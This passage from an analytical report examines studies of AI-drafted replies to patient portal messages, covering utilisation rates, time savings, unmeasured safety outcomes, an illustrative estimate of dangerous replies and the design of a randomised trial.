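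### How often clinicians use the drafts

Hu and colleagues summarise the pilots at Stanford and UW Health and a third by English and colleagues. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers NYU Langone, and *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers a large Dutch academic hospital. The utilisation rates differ widely:

| Pilot | Participants | Utilisation rate |
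|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues | 119 doctors, nurses and assistants | 12% |
| UW Health | 27 physicians | 17.5% |
| UW Health, follow-up | 44 staff, including 17 nurses | 35.8% |
| NYU Langone | 75 staff | 19.4% |
| Stanford | 162 clinicians | 20% |
| Dutch hospital | 100 physicians | 58% |

The Dutch figure is closer to the others when replies that kept little of the draft are excluded. Physicians there started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, but in 302 of those they kept less than a tenth of its text. They kept more than a tenth in only 227 replies, or 25% of the total. The Dutch team thinks some physicians may have opened the draft by accident. Use also varied by specialty, from 21% in oncology to 100% in orthopaedics, although every specialty had the same prompts.

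Stanford's 20% figure probably overstates how much AI text reached patients. It is an average of the clinicians' individual rates, so a clinician who answered three messages counts as much as one who answered 300. Clinicians sent an average of 79.3 replies each and started 8.6 of them from a draft, so about 11% of all replies began with AI text.

A low utilisation rate limits the harm that drafts can do, but a draft can influence a clinician who doesn't use it. A nurse who reads "this sounds like a muscle strain" and then clicks "Start Blank Reply" may still be anchored by the suggestion, and the utilisation rate doesn't measure that effect.

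At NYU Langone, the tool drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response. Some of those messages were probably thank-yous, and staff may have answered others by phone. The drafts still took up space on the screen, and a draft could influence what a nurse says on the phone as easily as what she writes.

### Time and workload

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and classified only one, run by UC San Diego, as a randomised controlled trial. In that study, 25 physicians got the AI drafts immediately, 27 got them later, and 70 served as a comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, physicians with drafts spent longer reading and wrote longer replies, but the time they spent replying did not change.

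Christopher Longhurst, the study's senior author, told UC San Diego that the longer replies suggested higher quality. That is possible, but the trial did not grade the replies. Longhurst also said the AI drafts had lowered physicians' cognitive burden.

Stanford's pilot provides better evidence on that point. Clinicians' average task load fell from 61 to 47 on a 100-point scale, and their work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, but they did not reply any faster. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and those who liked the tool may have been more likely to respond. The pilot also had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. If the relief is real, it could make care safer, because a less exhausted clinician may notice more. But it could also come from thinking less hard about each message, and the survey can't distinguish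 between these possibilities.

The Dutch physicians took a median of 153 seconds when they kept a substantial part of the draft and 157 seconds when they started from a blank reply, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They wrote faster with a draft but took longer to begin.

NYU Tandon reports that the median response at NYU Langone took 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without one, but that the time spent reviewing or ignoring drafts often cancelled the saving. Of 1,000 messages, about 200 got a reply, and staff started about 39 of those replies from a draft. Saving 24 seconds on each would total roughly 16 minutes, about the same time staff would spend if they looked at each of the other 961 drafts for one second.

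*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the largest study so far, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York. The researchers analysed 983,154 first replies that 1,542 clinicians sent to 272,091 patients between March 2023 and May 2025. After Columbia switched on Epic's drafting tool in December 2024, patients waited 8.6% longer for a first reply overall, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when the clinician used a draft.

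The two results have produced different headlines. Yesil's stresses that the tool does not always save time, while Overton's (2026) is *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*. Neither figure shows what the drafts caused. Clinicians probably chose drafts for messages that were easy to answer, and they might have answered those quickly anyway. The overall wait rose, so replies to other messages must have become slower, perhaps because staff had more text to read or more messages were arriving.

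The tool made no clear difference to after-hours work overall. But for messages that arrived outside working hours, using a draft raised the share of replies sent after hours by 4.52 percentage points. Yesil treats this as work spilling into clinicians' evenings, but it may benefit patients. If the woman with the sore calf writes at 7 p.m. on a Friday, a doctor who answers from home that night can send her for a scan before the weekend. However, Yesil notes that a faster reply is not necessarily accurate or safe.

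### Which outcomes researchers have studied

The review by Hu and colleagues sorts the measures in its 23 studies into five groups. Many studies used several:

| Type of measure | Studies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Information quality | 14 | Accuracy, completeness, relevance |
| Communication quality | 14 | Empathy, tone, readability |
| Users' views and experience | 12 | Satisfaction, trust, burnout |
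| Use and efficiency | 11 | Utilisation rate, reply time, length |
| Composite judgements | 10 | Usefulness, appropriateness, potential harm |

The list contains no missed diagnoses, emergency visits, complaints or adverse events. The closest measure is potential harm, meaning what a reader of the text thought might happen. Four studies assessed it, but only one, by English and colleagues, took place in live use. The other three include the oncology simulation by Chen and colleagues.

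Seven of the 23 studies took place in live records. All seven tested Epic's tool with GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about newer models. Hu and colleagues call for longer studies that track clinical outcomes.

The 2026 review by Guo and colleagues is broader, covering 366 studies of portal messaging, 35 of them about AI drafts. Its account of those 35 is similar to the earlier review's. Researchers examined quality, empathy, adoption, editing and time, and documented risks such as invented facts and misread clinical details. Guo and colleagues conclude that the effects on safety and patient-clinician relationships still need more robust evaluation.

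Researchers have the methods to fill this gap. The same review included 102 studies of the outcomes or effectiveness of portal messaging in general. Researchers have linked messaging to blood pressure control, diabetes care, cancer survival and the use of urgent care. One study reported that simpler instructions after prostate surgery were associated with fewer emergency department visits. Hospitals already hold the data for similar studies of AI drafts.

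The Dutch study measured only use, editing and time, but the team writes that its 58% utilisation rate implies safe use. The rate shows only that physicians were willing to click on the drafts. The team did take sensible precautions. Physicians completed mandatory online training, and six of them tested the tool in a dummy system for three months before launch.

At the Dutch hospital, a patient recovering from norovirus asked when to send in a stool sample. The draft suggested waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician advised four weeks and explained what would happen if the result was high. A score based on shared words counts the change from three to four like any other edit, and doesn't show whether the extra week mattered or whether another physician would have noticed.

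A 2026 comparison by Cao and colleagues favoured the Mayo Clinic's own drafting systems over Epic's, but they state that they did not measure patient outcomes or establish clinical safety. Dartmouth says its researchers next plan to study editing time, physicians' workload and how doctors and patients rate the drafts.

### Why harm could go unrecorded

Neither review describes an AI-assisted reply that injured a patient. The harms Hu and colleagues list are faults researchers found in drafts, two of which revealed teenagers' confidential information. Stanford's team reported no adverse safety signals from its pilot.

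This is weak evidence that no one has been harmed. Stanford's clinicians started only about 1,400 replies from drafts. Even if an audit of every one had found nothing dangerous, the true rate of dangerous replies could still have been as high as one in 470. The reviews could also have missed isolated injuries, because they collect research studies, and Guo and colleagues excluded brief reports, research letters and industry case studies. An injury would be more likely to surface in a hospital's incident reports, a complaint to a medical board or a malpractice claim, which can take years.

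Even there, it might not appear as a case involving AI. Suppose the woman with the sore calf gets a reply under a nurse's name telling her to keep icing the leg. Four days later she has a clot in her lung, and an ambulance takes her to a different hospital. The doctors there record the clot and the recent knee replacement, and may never see the message. If her own clinic looks into the case, it will find a reply that looks like an ordinary human mistake. The nurse may not remember whether she started from a draft, and the patient has no reason to ask whether she did.

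According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?*, members of UC San Diego's AI governance committee debated whether AI-drafted messages needed labels, since clinicians use other shortcuts too. They decided that labels were necessary for transparency. A label also helps anyone who later investigates a bad outcome, because they will know to look for the draft.

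Investigators could also use the EHR's logs, which record whether the clinician started from the draft. Researchers use these logs to calculate utilisation rates. Stanford has also archived drafts alongside the replies clinicians sent. A hospital that keeps both could determine within minutes whether the AI or the clinician wrote a dangerous sentence, but only if someone first suspects the message.

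Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. A physician who spots a dangerous draft will usually delete it and write another reply, which takes less time than filing a report. UW Health let clinicians give drafts a thumbs up or a thumbs down. A similar button that also let clinicians mark a draft as dangerous could record near misses, but not the errors they overlook.

### An illustrative estimate

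Without outcome data, the best available substitute is to multiply what different studies found at each step:

dangerous replies sent = replies × share started from a draft × share of drafts that are dangerous × share of dangerous drafts that reviewers miss

Take 1,000 replies and assume that clinicians start 20% of them from a draft, as in several pilots. Assume that 7.7% of drafts are dangerous, the combined rate of "severe" and "death" ratings in the oncology simulation, and that reviewers miss 70% of those, roughly the miss rate in the MedStar and Georgetown simulation:

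1,000 × 0.20 × 0.077 × 0.70 ≈ 11

If only 0.5% of drafts are dangerous, the result is much lower:

1,000 × 0.20 × 0.005 × 0.70 = 0.7

The first result is almost certainly too high for an ordinary clinic today. Its hazard rate comes from a 2023 model and unusually serious cancer cases, and it includes harms that the doctors may have thought unlikely. The 0.5% in the second calculation is an assumption, chosen to show how much the result depends on a number that nobody has measured in live use.

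The other inputs are uncertain too. Both results fall by almost half with Stanford's figure of 11% of all replies, and nearly triple with the Dutch hospital's 58%. Multiplying the shares also assumes that clinicians are as likely to start from a dangerous draft as from a safe one. They probably reject some of the dangerous ones, which would lower the result. But reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If they missed all of them, the second result would rise to 1.

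The estimate covers messages that could do serious harm, and fewer patients would actually be injured. The woman with the sore calf, for example, might show the message to her sister, a nurse, who drives her to the hospital.

Even the lower figure means about one dangerous reply in 1,400. A physician who answered 500 messages a week would send one roughly every three weeks, and might never find out if most of those patients came to no harm.

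### The harm that human replies do

The estimate also leaves out what would have happened without the drafts. Clinicians would have written to the same 200 patients in the example from scratch, and some of those replies would have been dangerous too. The share of AI-assisted replies that are dangerous is 5.4% on the high assumptions (0.077 × 0.70) and 0.35% on the low ones. Drafts make messages safer if clinicians writing unaided would have sent dangerous replies to a larger share of these patients.

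Nobody knows that share, because hospitals don't routinely check human replies for danger either. Drafts made answers safer in the study by Sharma and colleagues but not in the study with retina specialists. Both studies used general questions, so neither gives a rate for a busy American clinic.

Late and missing replies are a separate problem. Patients in the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed complained of delays, unclear messages and difficulty reaching a particular clinician. Some hesitated to write because they feared burdening their doctor, and others used the portal for urgent problems that should not have waited for a written answer. The review also cites suggestions that heavy message volume contributes to multitasking, interruptions and possibly medical errors.

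Whether a doctor replies personally can also depend on how the patient writes. *Want A Doc To Respond To Your Portal Message?* (Thompson, 2026) describes a study in which patients were more likely to get a direct reply from their doctor if they opened with a polite greeting, used the doctor's name, kept a positive tone and wrote a longer message. The effect was especially strong for patients from marginalised groups. A frightened man who types "chest tight again, what do I do" does none of these things. The finding shows that the human system has flaws of its own, though it doesn't prove that he would come to harm, since a nurse may still answer him promptly.

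Drafts help with these problems only if they lead to earlier or better replies. The evidence on speed is mixed. At Columbia the average wait grew after the rollout, and at NYU Langone most messages got no written reply even though each had a draft. A draft doesn't move an urgent message to the top of the in-basket, so software that sorts messages might do more for the man with the tight chest. Guo and colleagues cite a live deployment of an automatic routing tool that reportedly sorted messages accurately and shortened response times. The tool did not write replies, so it could not put false reassurance in them.

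The live pilots compared AI drafts only with usual practice. The fairest comparison may be with other uses of the same money and effort, such as hiring another nurse to answer messages or routing urgent messages faster.

### A study that would settle the matter

A health system could start with an audit, using data it already has. The audit would need two samples.

The first would be a random sample of patients' messages, including those that staff answered by phone or not at all. Clinicians with access to the full chart would judge how urgent each problem was and whether the response reflected that. They would not be told which replies began as AI drafts, though they might guess from a reply's length. A second team would then compare each AI draft with the sent version and count how many dangerous errors the clinician removed. This would replace the two weakest numbers in the estimate, the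 hazard rate and the miss rate, with figures from real care.

The second sample would start from bad outcomes. Investigators would list patients who went to an emergency department, entered hospital or died within, say, two weeks of writing to the clinic, then read the preceding exchange. Dangerous replies are rare, so this would find more of them than random sampling. It could not show how often they occur, because patients who received a dangerous reply but avoided these outcomes would not be on the list. The sample should also include records from other hospitals where possible, since the woman with the clot did not go back to her own.

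An audit can't show whether drafts cause harm, because clinicians choose which drafts to use. Columbia's results have the same weakness. To measure harm caused by drafts, a health system would have to choose at random who gets them. One practical way is to switch the tool on in some clinics before others, in random order. This resembles UC San Diego's waiting list but assigns whole clinics, so that colleagues who share an in-basket work under the same conditions.

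In clinics still waiting for the tool, the system would write drafts but hide them from clinicians, as NYU Langone did before its launch. Researchers could then compare these drafts with the replies that unaided clinicians sent to the same patients. They should compare clinics by whether the tool was on, not by which replies used it, so that the results include cases where a draft influenced a clinician who then started from a blank reply.

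The main outcome should be how long patients with urgent problems wait for appropriate care. The researchers should also count unnecessary urgent visits, because a tool could shorten the wait by sending everyone in. They should also track complaints and measure patients' trust before and after they learn about the AI.

Such a trial would have to be large. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, is:

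n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of urgent cases that go wrong in the two groups. Suppose that 10% of patients with urgent problems wait dangerously long after writing, and that drafts raise this to 13%. The trial would need about 1,770 urgent cases in each group. If 2% of messages are urgent, it would need about 177,000 messages in total, which is about three weeks of medical advice requests at a system the size of Emory.

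But if clinicians use drafts for only a fifth of replies, and drafts have no effect on the rest, the same three-point increase among AI-assisted replies becomes an increase of 0.6 points overall, from 10% to 10.6%. The trial would then need about 40,000 urgent cases in each group, or four million messages. Randomising whole clinics would raise the number further, because patients at the same clinic tend to get similar care. Several large health systems together could still collect that many messages in about a year, but a pilot with 919 replies could not detect an effect of this size.

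Four million messages are too many for human reviewers to read, so a language model could screen them for urgent ones, with clinicians checking the messages it selects and a random sample of the rest. The screening model should differ from the one that writes the drafts, because two copies of the same model might miss the same emergencies.

The trial should also include the kinds of message that Stanford's pilot excluded, such as those from relatives writing on a patient's behalf. An emergency is likely to be missed when, for example, a daughter writes for her confused father. People over 55 sent 65% of the portal messages in Dartmouth's data, so the trial's results matter a good deal to older patients.

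The trial should run for at least a year. The pilots at Stanford and the Dutch hospital lasted five and 16 weeks, respectively, when the tool was new and clinicians may have read its drafts with unusual care. If clinicians become less careful with experience, the replies they approve in the twelfth month will be better evidence of the danger than those they approve in the first.
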